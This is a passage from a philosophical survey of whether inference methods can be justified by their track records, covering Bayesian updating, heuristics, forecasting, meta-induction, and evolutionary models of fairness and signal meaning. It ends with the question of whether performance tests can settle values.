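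## Can methods of prediction and inference be ranked by their track records?

The accuracy arguments allow people to start from foolish priors. Another way to choose a method of inference is by its track record. Researchers have compared methods in simulations, on real data and in trials with people. These comparisons produce rankings, but the rankings depend on the task, the amount of data and what counts as doing well. Relying on them also assumes that a method that worked in the past will keep working, which is what a defender of induction has to justify. A theorem about weighting methods by their past success avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't show that any method will succeed.

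### A bonus for the best explanation

To apply Bayes' rule to a set of rival hypotheses, a person multiplies her credence in each by the probability that it gives to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, compares this with a rule that first adds a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. After learning E, her new credence in hypothesis Hᵢ is

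(P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + bᵢ) / Σⱼ (P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) + bⱼ),

where b is a fixed number c for the best explanation and zero for the others. If c is zero, this is Bayes' rule.

In Douven's coin experiments, the chance of heads is one of eleven values (0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%), which all start with the same credence. The best explanation is the value closest to the share of heads so far. If the first toss lands heads, the credence that the coin always lands heads rises from 0.09 to 0.18 under Bayes' rule. With a bonus of 0.05 for the best explanation, it rises to 0.26 instead.

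Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each value and recorded when each rule first gave the true value a credence above 0.9. The most common time was around the 100th toss with the bonus, whichever coin it was, and usually well after that with Bayes' rule. But the bonus often goes to the wrong hypothesis early on. After ten tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 75% chance that the number of heads isn't exactly five, in which case a false hypothesis gets the bonus. For most of the coins, the bonus rule had a slightly higher average Brier penalty than Bayes' rule, though the differences were not statistically significant.

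Trpin and Pellert (2019), in *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, ran similar simulations in which the two agents were only partly certain how each toss landed. Their version of the bonus rule was again faster than its Bayesian counterpart, and it was generally more accurate too.

A rule can be more accurate than Bayes' rule in most cases even though Bayes' rule provably has the best expected accuracy. Pettigrew (2020), in *Accuracy and explanation*, discusses an earlier experiment of Douven's that helps to explain this. Douven compared the two rules' penalties at five points in each sequence of 1,000 tosses. The bonus rule usually had the lower penalty, but usually only by a little, and when its penalty was higher, it was often much higher. Bayes' rule therefore did better on average despite losing most of the comparisons. Douven thinks one could reasonably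 care more about being the more accurate in most cases than about average accuracy. Pettigrew compares this preference with taking a drug that has a two-thirds chance of helping slightly and a one-third chance of doing great harm.

Pettigrew also objects to using speed as a score. A rule could ignore the first nine tosses and, after the tenth, permanently assign probability 1 to whichever value of the coin's bias matches the share of heads. Such a rule reaches the truth at the tenth toss or never, so it is faster than both of Douven's rules on his measure. But with a fair coin, it settles on a false value about three quarters of the time.

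The bonus rule can also give different results when the same evidence is described in different ways. Suppose five of the first ten tosses land heads, and someone updates once on all ten. Under Bayes' rule, her credence that the coin is fair becomes 0.27, whether she conditions on the exact sequence or only on the number of heads. With a bonus of 0.05, it becomes more than 0.99 if she conditions on the sequence and 0.55 if she conditions on the number. This happens because any exact sequence is very improbable, so the bonus is much larger than the other terms in the calculation. Douven avoids the problem by updating after every toss, but nothing in his rule explains why the order of the tosses should matter so much to a question about the coin's bias.

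### Doctors who can't wait

Douven's main defence of the bonus rule is that speed sometimes matters more than accuracy. He simulated doctors in an intensive care unit who receive one test result at a time and treat a patient once their credence in some diagnosis exceeds 0.9. The right treatment lowers the patient's risk of death and the wrong one raises it, and the risk also grows over time. Of the 200 doctors, 50 used Bayes' rule, 50 used the bonus rule and the other 100 used two related rules that also reward good explanations. After each doctor had treated 100 patients, the half whose patients had the best survival rates went on to the next generation, along with a copy of each.

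Douven ran this simulation 100 times, for 100 generations each, and the Bayesians always died out. The bonus rule was usually the most common at the end. Its remaining users had an average bonus of only about 0.01. Of their patients, 87.3% survived, compared with 87.1% and 87.2% for the two related rules. With a different model of how the risk of death grows, one of those two rules came first. Douven tried many variations, and the Bayesians won in none of them.

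However, the simulation makes every doctor wait for a credence of 0.9, whereas a Bayesian who wanted to save lives would treat as soon as treatment gave the patient a better chance than waiting for another test. The program makes all eleven possible conditions equally likely, as the Bayesian doctors assume at the start. If a Bayesian knew how the program generated patients and timed her treatments this way, no other rule could save more patients on average. Pettigrew makes a similar point about a game in which players must raise their hands at a credence of 0.9. The simulation also let selection adjust the size of the bonus, but nothing about the Bayesian doctors. It does show that a small bonus can help someone whose threshold is fixed too high. To test Bayes' rule itself, Douven would have to let the Bayesians' threshold evolve too.

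### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

Douven chose the environment in these simulations. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein instead tested several methods on 20 real data sets. A typical task was to say which of two high schools had the higher dropout rate, given cues such as attendance and test scores, which the researchers had reduced to yes-or-no values.

Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, combines all the cues and gives each a weight that reflects its relation to the others. Take The Best is much simpler. It ranks the cues by how often each is right when the two schools differ on it, checks them in that order until it finds one on which the schools differ, and chooses by that cue alone. The researchers set up each method on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

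| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the cases used to set it up | Correct on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting all cues equally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fits the old cases best, but its accuracy drops by 9 percentage points on new ones, compared with 4 for Take The Best. A test that scored methods only on the cases used to set them up would have wrongly ranked regression first. Ignoring information doesn't always help, though. Exploring Economics, an educational website, cites Minimalist's poor results as an example of using too little information.

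Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain such results by dividing a method's error into parts. If a method predicts a number, its average squared error is

bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the method's predictions are from the truth when averaged over many possible samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is error that no method can avoid. Regression has to estimate how all the cues work together, so in a small sample its weights depend heavily on which cases happen to be in it. Take The Best ignores most of the relations between cues, which gives it more bias in many environments but less variance. With enough data, variance matters less and regression can become as accurate as Take The Best.

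The gap between regression and Take The Best was smaller in later tests. The two methods predicted new cases about equally well when the cues kept their full numerical values. In other simulations, a version of Take The Best that used numerical values did well even with very small samples.

In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that Take The Best and counting cues equally are limiting cases of Bayesian inference with extremely strong priors. Ordinary regression is at the other end, with priors so weak that they have no effect. In all their simulations, priors of intermediate strength did best. So the success of Take The Best counts against the advice to give all the data full weight, but not against Bayes' rule. It also gives some empirical guidance on choosing priors, which the accuracy arguments for Bayes' rule don't provide.

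### Training people to forecast

Advice that works well in a computer program may not help people who try to follow it. Researchers tested this in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. In Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, one of the groups describes how it randomly assigned forecasters to receive either training in probabilistic reasoning or no training. It also had some people work alone and others in teams.

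In the training, forecasters learned to watch for common biases and to use reference classes. For example, to predict whether a leader will lose office this year, a forecaster should start with how often leaders in similar positions have lost office. Forecasters were also advised to average estimates when several were available.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues 2016) reports results from four years of forecasting tournaments. Forecasters who received less than an hour of training had Brier penalties 6 to 11% lower than those of the control group. For comparison, someone who gives a probability of 70% to events that do happen receives a penalty of 0.18 each time, and could reduce it by a similar amount by saying 71 or 72% instead. The gain is modest, but remarkable for so little training, since people applied it to very varied questions over many months.

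Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the improvement. The trial therefore supports the hypothetical imperative that anyone who wants accurate forecasts should take a course like this one. It doesn't show which of the course's rules improved the forecasts, a question Chang and colleagues leave to later work. It is also weak evidence for coherence or Bayes' rule, because a forecaster can use good reference classes without having coherent credences, and vice versa.

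The tournaments also tested whether a person's record predicts later accuracy. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events and found that forecasting skill was fairly consistent over the two years. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so less informed people might show a different pattern. In the 2014 study, Mellers and colleagues also found that accuracy improved when they put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. Picking people by their earlier scores evidently worked, although part of the improvement may have come from working with other good forecasters.

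### Why a good record can't vouch for itself

Anyone who uses these results to choose a method for next year assumes that next year will be like the years the results came from. This is induction, the projection of past patterns into the future, so using the results to justify induction itself would be circular. As Schurz (2023) explains, David Hume argued in the 18th century that we can't justify induction by pointing out that it has worked so far.

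Using induction's track record to justify induction is circular, and the circularity matters because a foolish method can pass the same kind of test. A counter-inductivist expects past patterns to reverse, so after a hundred sunny days he predicts rain. His method has nearly always failed, so by his own rule he should expect it to succeed next time. Each method passes by its own standard, and only someone who already accepts induction will take the two records as a reason to prefer it.

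Simulations don't avoid the problem. Douven's program shows what happens with coins whose chances stay fixed, but a person needs some reason to think her own situation resembles the program. Random assignment doesn't avoid it either, because it can show that training worked in past tournaments but not that it will work in the next one.

### Weighting methods by past success

Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* assesses Gerhard Schurz's attempt to escape the circle. Schurz refines an idea from Hans Reichenbach, who held that if any method of prediction works in the long run, we will discover this by induction. Schurz applies induction to methods rather than to events. His meta-inductivist tracks the available methods' predictions and scores, and uses them to make her own prediction.

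Averaging the methods' forecasts, with more weight on the more successful methods, is safer than copying whichever method has been most successful so far. Suppose one method always predicts rain, another always predicts dry weather, and the weather happens to contradict whichever has the better record. Each method is right about half the time, but a person who copies the leader is always wrong.

A standard way to rank methods by their track records comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. Suppose a forecaster takes a weighted average of the forecasts of m methods in each of n rounds, and each forecast receives a penalty between 0 and 1. She gives a method with a total penalty of L so far a weight of e^(−ηL), where η controls how quickly she loses trust in methods that do badly. The penalty for an average of several forecasts must never exceed the average of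 their penalties, which holds for squared and absolute errors. Let A be her total penalty after n rounds and B that of the best method. One can then calculate the most by which A could exceed B.

1. Each method starts with a weight of 1, so the weights add up to m. Every penalty shrinks the weight of the method that receives it. If the forecaster has a high penalty in some round, the methods she trusted must have high penalties too, so the sum of the weights falls sharply. A standard inequality shows that after n rounds the logarithm of this sum is at most ln m − ηA + nη²/8.
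2. The sum can't be smaller than the weight of the best method alone, so its logarithm is at least −ηB.
3. Putting these together gives A − B ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / n). Dividing by n then gives a bound on her regret per round:

(A − B)/n ≤ √(ln m / (2n)).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, and she can finish at most 33.9 points behind the best method, or about 0.034 per round. With 100,000 rounds, the per-round limit is a tenth of that. Adding methods raises the limit slowly. With 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds, it is 0.059 per round. If she doesn't know the number of rounds in advance, she can adjust η as she goes, which makes the limit somewhat larger.

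The bound holds even if an enemy chooses the events after seeing her forecast, so the proof doesn't depend on the future resembling the past. A method that did well for 500 rounds may suddenly start to fail, but it then loses weight, and the bound already accounts for her losses in the meantime.

But the bound only compares her with the methods on her list. If the best of them averages a penalty of 0.5, she may also end up with 0.5 or slightly more. A better method doesn't help her if nobody has thought of it, or if she can't see its forecasts until after the event. The bound also concerns a total over many rounds, so a person who has to make a single important prediction can't be sure that the weighted average will be close to the best forecast available.

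### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to conflict with this. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, gives a simple case. Suppose every possible sequence of yes-or-no events, such as coin tosses, is equally probable. After two heads in a row, or a thousand, the sequences that continue with heads are as probable as those that continue with tails, so the probability of another head is one half. If we average over all sequences with equal weights, every method, including the counter-inductivist's, is therefore right half the time. In 1996 David Wolpert proved much more general theorems of this kind.

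The two results are compatible. Suppose ten methods guess at random for 1,000 rounds and are penalized by their absolute error. Each method's expected total penalty is about 500 points, but the luckiest of the ten will probably finish with about 476. The meta-inductivist's expected penalty is also 500, since no forecast can do better in such a world. She finishes about 24 points behind the best method, which is within the limit of 34.

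Averaging over all sequences hides what the meta-inductivist gains. A person who always says 50% gets exactly 500 points whatever happens, and the meta-inductivist also averages 500 if all sequences are equally probable. But she does far better on the few sequences with a pattern that one of her methods can find, and slightly worse on the many others. If one of her methods is always to say 50%, she can never get more than 534 points, so she has a chance of large gains and can do at most 34 points worse than the person who always says 50%.

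Whether that is worthwhile seems to depend on how probable the patterned sequences are. Schurz replies that the guarantee for meta-induction doesn't rely on any prior, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems implicitly depend on a uniform one. A uniform prior over sequences is indeed an odd choice of neutral prior, since it makes learning from experience impossible. But Wolpert also shows that, loosely speaking, for any two methods, each is expected to do better than the other on equally many priors. So anyone who claims that meta-induction will probably beat a particular rival still needs some view about which worlds are probable.

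### Betting against a mathematician

A similar approach works for reasoning about mathematics. Under the laws of probability, a person should be certain of every mathematical truth that follows from her axioms, but nobody has time to work them all out. She might reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that a particular uncomputed digit of π is a 7, although her axioms determine the digit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for such credences.

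"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and prices can change each day as a separate program proves more claims. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell these shares. Each must run reasonably fast (in polynomial time), and its trades must change smoothly as prices change. The claims proved by a given day determine the most and least that a trader's holdings might be worth. A trader exploits the market if, over time, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed amount. The prices meet the standard if no such trader exploits them.

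This is a weaker requirement than avoiding every Dutch book. The market may lose some money to a trader, as long as the losses eventually stop. Suppose it keeps setting a price of 20 cents on claims that particular distant digits of π are 7, though only a tenth of those claims are true. A trader can make more and more money by selling these shares every day. Prices that meet the standard must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a pattern that predicts the digits better.

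Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to calculate such prices. Their method runs through a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing. The prices converge and are coherent in the limit. The method also comes to assign high credence to provable claims of a recognisable kind before anyone has found the proofs.

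As with meta-induction, the guarantee is relative to a class of rivals, here all the traders that run fast enough. That class is far larger than any list of ten methods, but the guarantee is much less useful in practice, because there is no helpful limit on how long the prices take to become good and the calculation is far too slow. Resisting these traders also counts as good reasoning only by definition. Someone who needs an answer soon may care more about a method's short-term errors than about whether it would eventually stop losing money.

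### Does this justify induction?

Schurz's theorem supports induction in two steps. It first gives people a reason to weight the available methods by their past success, without assuming that this success will continue. The record then shows that inductive methods, including those of science, have done much better than prophecy or guesswork, so people should give inductive methods most of the weight. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) extends this approach from predictions to general claims.

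Sterkenburg thinks the argument comes close to justifying induction, with two qualifications. The argument needs the premise that something recognisable as the scientific method has been more successful than its rivals, and it only justifies sticking with that method for now, since a rival might overtake it. The premise seems easy to grant, because one can accept this claim about the past without expecting the future to be similar. The second qualification is a real limit, but a track record may be unable to justify more than using the method for now.

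So past success can justify relying on a method without assuming induction, but only for someone who aims to do nearly as well, over many predictions, as the best method she can consult. It doesn't show that even the best of these methods will predict well. To conclude that, she has to assume that some of the patterns she has seen will continue, as the forecasters did when they looked up a reference class.

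## Do models of evolving fairness and signalling explain justice and meaning?

A norm's success can be a reason to adopt it, and can also help explain how it became common. In evolutionary models, a rule spreads if its followers have more offspring or more imitators than other people do, and researchers look for conditions under which a population ends up with a rule like one of ours. Such models show how people could have come to divide things equally, and how arbitrary signals could have begun to carry information. But explaining why people follow a norm is different from giving them a reason to follow it. The models of fairness don't show that equal division is just, and the models of signalling don't settle exactly what a signal refers to.

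### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms imagines two people dividing a cake to which neither has a special claim. Each writes down the share she demands. If the demands total 100% or less, each gets her demand, and otherwise neither gets anything. Nearly everyone demands half, but self-interest alone doesn't explain this. If one person demands two thirds, the other does best by demanding one third, and neither can then gain by changing only her own demand. The same is true of any two positive demands that total exactly 100%.

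Skyrms therefore asks which demands would spread in a large population whose members meet at random. He uses the replicator dynamics, a model in which rules that earn more than the average become more common. If xᵢ is the share of the population that follows rule i, uᵢ is the rule's average payoff and ū is the average payoff of the whole population, the rule's share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × uᵢ / ū.

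The payoff can stand for children who inherit the rule or for people who imitate it. (Axelrod used much the same idea when he let successful programs become more common.)

Suppose a third of the population is modest and demands a third of the cake, a third is fair and demands half, and a third is greedy and demands two thirds. Modest people always get their third. Fair people get their half unless they meet someone greedy, so they also average 1/3. Greedy people get their two thirds only when they meet someone modest, so they average 2/9. In the next generation, 37.5% are modest, 37.5% are fair and 25% are greedy. Fair people now average 0.375, more than either other group, and they eventually take over.

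But a population can also get stuck. Suppose that half are modest and half are greedy. Greedy people get two thirds of the cake half the time and nothing the other half, so everyone averages 1/3. If greedy people become more common, they meet each other more often and get less, so their numbers fall again. A newcomer who demands half gets it when she meets a modest person and gets nothing when she meets a greedy one, so she averages only 1/4 and her rule dies out. Everyone would get more if they all demanded half, but the population can't get there by small steps.

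Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points for a game in which people divide ten dimes. Equal division took over in 62% of the runs. In another 27%, the population ended up split between people who demanded four dimes and people who demanded six. In other versions of the game, equal division took over in 57% to 63% of runs. These percentages depend on treating every starting mix as equally likely, so they aren't estimates of how likely a human society was to become fair.

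### The effect of like meeting like

Equal division does much better if people tend to meet others who make the same demand. When Skyrms matched people this way in 20% of their meetings and left the rest random, nearly every population that started with all three demands ended up dividing equally.

A short calculation shows why. Greedy people now waste more of their meetings on each other, so in a population without fair people their share falls to 37.5%, where they again average 1/3. A small group of fair newcomers would then average

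0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 1/2 = 0.35,

which is more than 1/3, so their rule spreads. The same sum shows that fair newcomers can get started whenever e is above 1/6.

Skyrms defended the assumption by pointing out that relatives often live near each other and resemble each other. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reply that he also wants his model to cover people who choose their demands by reasoning. Of these people, only the fair ones would have a motive to seek out their own kind, because modest people get their third from anyone and greedy people do best by avoiding each other.

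In D'Arms and colleagues' simulations, the unequal outcome returned when only fair people sought each other out. With e at 0.2, fair newcomers in the evenly split population would average 0.30, which is too little for them to spread. When greedy people also avoided each other, the range of starting points that led to the unequal outcome grew by about 67%. It grew by another 13% or so when being choosy about partners lowered people's payoffs, because modest people don't need to be choosy.

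Alexander and Skyrms offer a way to get correlated meetings without assuming them. They placed 10,000 people on a grid, where each person played against her eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better than she had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of the runs, after an average of about 16 generations. The exceptions all started with fewer than 17 people who demanded half.

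Equal division spreads from the edges of small clusters. On a straight border between people who demand five dimes and a mixed group who demand four or six, a person who demands six has three neighbours who demand five, so she can earn at most 30 dimes, all from her other five neighbours. Her neighbours across the border earn 35 in the same situation, so she copies one of them. When Alexander and Skyrms gave people new random neighbours in every generation, equal division won only 68 to 70% of the time, which shows that fixed neighbours made most of the difference.

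Alexander also answered D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*. The model is a good reply to the charge that the correlation has no source, but it assumes that people stay put and imitate their neighbours. D'Arms and colleagues were asking about people who choose their partners and reason about what to demand.

Other changes to the model matter too. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* argues that the results are very different if genes determine people's demands. In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) add a rule of demanding one third or two thirds at random, with equal chances. Once everyone follows this rule, fair newcomers again average only 1/4, so the population is as secure against them as the evenly split one was.

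In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) accepts that correlation can work against equality. He describes a model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young in which everyone carries one of two visible tags. In one possible outcome, the tags turn into social classes. People with the same tag share equally, but when two people with different tags meet, the one with the first tag always takes two thirds and the other always accepts one third.

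These models show that equal division can easily arise under some conditions. To know whether it actually arose this way, we would need to know how our ancestors shared things. Barrett and colleagues doubt that our ancestors made simultaneous demands and lost everything if they asked for too much. D'Arms and colleagues suggest a looser reading of the game, in which food spoils or a damaging fight breaks out if people can't agree. That is more realistic, but people in these situations usually know each other and can choose whom to deal with, which brings back the problem about partners. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) cites experiments suggesting that evolutionary models explain people's behaviour better than theories of rational choice do. These experiments support his general approach, but they are only indirect evidence about the history of a particular norm.

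### Does the explanation justify equal division?

Skyrms doesn't claim to have justified the norm. He says an evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do", and that existing social contracts are not altogether admirable.

Even as an explanation, the model covers only part of our sense of justice. Barrett and colleagues point out that many people think an equal split is unjust if one person did more of the work or would benefit more. People might also demand half for reasons unrelated to justice. If a person thinks the other player is just like her and will demand whatever she does, she can expect to gain most by demanding half. Followers of EDT cooperate with a twin by the same reasoning. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, responds to the wider complaint that such models never specify what they are meant to explain. He suggests that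 they could explain moral emotions, if we understand emotions by what they do.

Equal division's higher total payoff is a reason to prefer it to a population that wastes cake, but not to an unequal one that wastes nothing. Everyone gets half a cake in the fair population and averages only a third in the evenly split one, so even greedy people would be better off if everyone were fair. In the population with social classes, one person takes two thirds and the other one third, so nothing is wasted. The total is the same as under equal division, so a test that scored populations by their total payoff would rank the two equally.

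To prefer equal shares, we need a principle like the one Alexander and Skyrms call equity, that people in the same position should get the same amount. It supports equal division of the cake directly, and would do so even if equal division had never evolved. The model doesn't supply this principle. Self-interest doesn't either, because a person living among greedy and modest people earns less by demanding half.

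Some philosophers think evolutionary explanations undermine our moral beliefs. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street directs this argument at realists, who hold that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has had a large influence on our values. For example, nearly everyone thinks parents should take special care of their children, and people who thought so left more descendants. Street asks realists how this influence relates to moral truth.

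Realists could say that there is no relation between natural selection and the truth about value. Then it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed us towards true beliefs about value. Or they could say that our ancestors benefited from recognising moral truths. Street replies that it is simpler to suppose that certain values led people to act in ways that helped them reproduce, which would explain why we hold those values whether or not they are correct. She concludes that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, not that nothing is valuable.

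Skyrms's model illustrates her point. The same process leads to equal division from some starting points and to a mix of greedy and modest people from others. If people in the mixed population came to feel that their arrangement was right, selection would have produced their conviction in the same way as ours. The explanation of why we believe in cliffs refers to actual cliffs, because people who couldn't see them fell off, but the cake model refers only to payoffs and not to justice.

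David Enoch has defended the realist reply that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection pushed us towards values that promote something good, and it is no coincidence that many of our values are roughly right. But this reply starts from a value judgement that selection would have given us whether or not it was true, much as the circular defence of induction starts from induction. Enoch's defenders can answer that we also have to rely on our senses to check our senses. That seems a fair defence of people who already trust their moral judgements, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust such judgements.

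Street's argument depends on true claims about how our values evolved, so a model of how they could have evolved isn't enough. The objections by D'Arms and colleagues therefore also count against anyone who tries to debunk fairness with the cake game. If the game doesn't explain why we value equal shares, it can't be evidence that we value them for reasons unrelated to the truth.

### How arbitrary signals come to carry information

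In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis asked how a signal can have a meaning by convention if people had no language yet in which to agree on it. He described a game for two players who want the same thing. The sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, and shows either a red or a blue flag. The receiver sees only the flag and chooses act A or act B. Both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't.

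There are two perfect conventions. Red can go with A and blue with B, or the other way round. Once the players follow either convention, neither player can gain by departing from it alone. But nothing about the flags favours one convention over the other, and Lewis's account relies on players who have expectations about each other's expectations. Skyrms asked whether much simpler learners could arrive at a convention.

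Suppose the sender has an urn for each state, each containing one red and one blue ball. She draws a ball from the urn for the current state, shows the flag of that colour and puts the ball back. The receiver has an urn for each flag, each containing one ball for act A and one for act B. If he chooses the right act, both players add another ball of the kind they drew to the urn they drew it from. Otherwise, they change nothing.

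At first, the flags mean nothing and the players succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is A and, by chance, the sender shows red and the receiver chooses act A. She will now show red in state A with probability 2/3, and he will respond to red with act A with the same probability. Red is also slightly informative now, because if the two states are equally likely, seeing it raises the probability of state A from 50% to 57%.

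The success also affects what the sender learns to do in state B. Showing red there now leads to the right act only a third of the time, while showing blue still does so half the time, so blue is more likely to earn her a new ball. An accidental success with one flag in one state therefore helps the other flag become the signal for the other state.

In 2009 Raffaele Argiento, Robin Pemantle, Skyrms and Stanislav Volkov proved that if the two states are equally likely, these learners reach a perfect convention in the long run with probability 1. Which of the two conventions they reach depends on chance. Neither player needs to understand the game, or even know that there is another player.

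The result doesn't extend to larger games. In simulations by Jeffrey Barrett (not the Barrett who reviewed Skyrms's book), the learners failed to reach a full convention in about 10% of runs with three states, flags and acts, 22% with four and 59% with eight. With three states, for example, the sender may use red for both A and B, and use blue and green interchangeably for C. The receiver then has to guess between acts A and B when he sees red. If he always chooses act C on seeing blue or green, the sender can't do better by showing one of those flags in state B. The players therefore keep succeeding only two thirds of the time, although a perfect convention is available.

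Huttegger found similar limits under the replicator dynamics. With two equally likely states, almost every population ends up with a perfect convention. But if state A is much more common than B, a population can settle on always choosing act A, which succeeds 90% of the time if A occurs 90% of the time. Senders then gain nothing by signalling because receivers ignore them, and receivers gain nothing by paying attention because the signals are uninformative. Some failures also depend on how the players learn. In simulations by Barrett and Kevin Zollman, learners who gradually forgot their past successes did better, because forgetting allowed them to abandon a poor convention.

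### What does a signal refer to?

The simulations explain how red comes to carry information about state A without anyone assigning it that role. But once the convention is established, red goes with act A just as reliably as with state A, so we could translate it as "the state is A" or as "do act A". Lewis noticed this, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either translation, because both players succeed in exactly the same cases.

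Even if we treat the signal as a description, what it describes may be unclear. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, and certain cells in its visual system fire when it does. It also snaps at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it. The cells could be signalling "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the signal means "fly" or "food", but has represented the pellet correctly if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet is useless as food.

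The frog's evolutionary history doesn't obviously settle what its signal represents. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were edible insects, so a frog that detected one also detected the other. Jerry Fodor argued that we therefore can't tell from selection which of them the signal represents. Ruth Millikan answered that the signal represents what must be there for the rest of the frog to benefit from snapping, which is food. Karen Neander thought that it represents what the frog's visual system responds to, namely something small, dark and moving.

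Measuring the information in the signal doesn't decide between Neander's answer and Millikan's either. Suppose that the cells fire only for small dark moving things, and 99% of these are food. When the cells fire, something small, dark and moving is certainly there, and there is a 99% chance that it is food. By that measure Neander's answer looks better, but only food helps the frog to survive, which favours Millikan's. Simulating a pond full of pellets might not settle the question, because frogs that evolved there would have a different history, and their signals might have a different meaning.

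The problem is easy to miss in Lewis's game because the person who writes the program decides what counts as a state. If she lists "fly" and "no fly" as the two states, the signal will seem to mean "fly". If she lists "small dark moving thing" and "nothing moving", the same learning process will produce a signal that seems to mean "small dark moving thing".

### Beliefs that make actions succeed

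Success semantics is an attempt to settle such questions by considering what would make actions succeed. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars because eating them has made it ill. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we can say that the chicken believes they are poisonous. In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed this into a general theory, in which a belief's content is the condition that would guarantee the success of the actions it leads to. An action succeeds if it satisfies the desire behind it.

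The theory settles what the frog's signal means only if we know what the frog wants. If it wants food, snapping succeeds when there is food in front of it, and the signal means "food". If it only wants to catch the moving thing, snapping at a pellet succeeds too. So the theory also needs an account of what desires are about. Whyte proposed that a desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that obtained it. This seems to imply that the frog wants food, but the proposal seems harder to apply to human desires, some of which never go away and some of which go away for the wrong reasons.

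The main objection, which Robert Brandom pressed in 1994, is that an action's success usually depends on much more than one belief. Suppose Ann wants to get home and believes the last bus leaves at ten, so she arrives at the stop when her watch shows five to ten. She will succeed only if the bus leaves at ten, her watch is right and the road is open. The theory seems to imply that her belief about the bus is partly about her watch and the road.

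A defender can point out that the same belief would lead to other actions if Ann had other desires. If she wanted to see a friend off, she would go to the stop even if the road was closed further along the route. The state of the road therefore affects the success of only some of these actions, while the departure time affects them all. But an inaccurate watch could also make them all fail. The defender might therefore consider only cases in which Ann's other beliefs, including the one about her watch, are true. That uses the truth of other beliefs to explain what this one means, but the theory was supposed to explain what it is for any belief to be true.

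Even if the contents of all Ann's beliefs could be worked out together, like the unknowns in a set of equations, there might be more than one solution. Some conditions for success, such as the absence of an earthquake, may also not correspond to anything she has ever thought about. Lewis's game avoids these difficulties because each act depends on a single signal and the programmer has already specified what counts as success.

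## Can a performance test settle which values to hold?

People who disagree about values often disagree about what counts as success, unlike the players in Lewis's signalling game, who want the same thing. In that case, a test can show which rule does best by each side's standard, but not which standard to use. It can still change someone's mind about a value, for instance by showing that the value depends on a false belief or gets in the way of something they care about more. Some philosophers have tried to learn more from experience, but their accounts all depend on a value judgement that the experience doesn't supply.

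### The choice of a score

Suppose three people have to pick a rule for sharing what they produce. Under the unequal rule, two of them get 10 and the third gets 1. Under the equal rule, each gets 6. The unequal rule has the higher total, 21 against 18, but the equal rule is better for the worst-off person, who gets 6 instead of 1.

More data wouldn't settle which rule is better. The three could try each rule for a century and get the same figures every year. Supporters of both rules would accept all the figures and still disagree. The general argument has three steps:

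1. A test ranks rules only by a score.
2. Anyone who chooses a score is judging which outcomes are better, and this is a judgement of value.
3. The test's ranking depends on that judgement, so the test can't by itself justify it.

However many tests someone runs, she has to accept some score for a reason other than its performance in a test. Suppose she tests two scores by comparing societies that maximise the total with societies that protect the worst-off, to see which last longer. She is then using survival as her score, and she would need a reason to value survival above the other two.

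A compromise has the same problem. The three could add up the square roots of their shares, so that an extra unit counts for less the more a person already has. The equal rule then scores higher, 7.35 to 7.32. If they raised each share to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5, the unequal rule would score higher, 8.96 to 8.79. They couldn't learn from observation which power to use.

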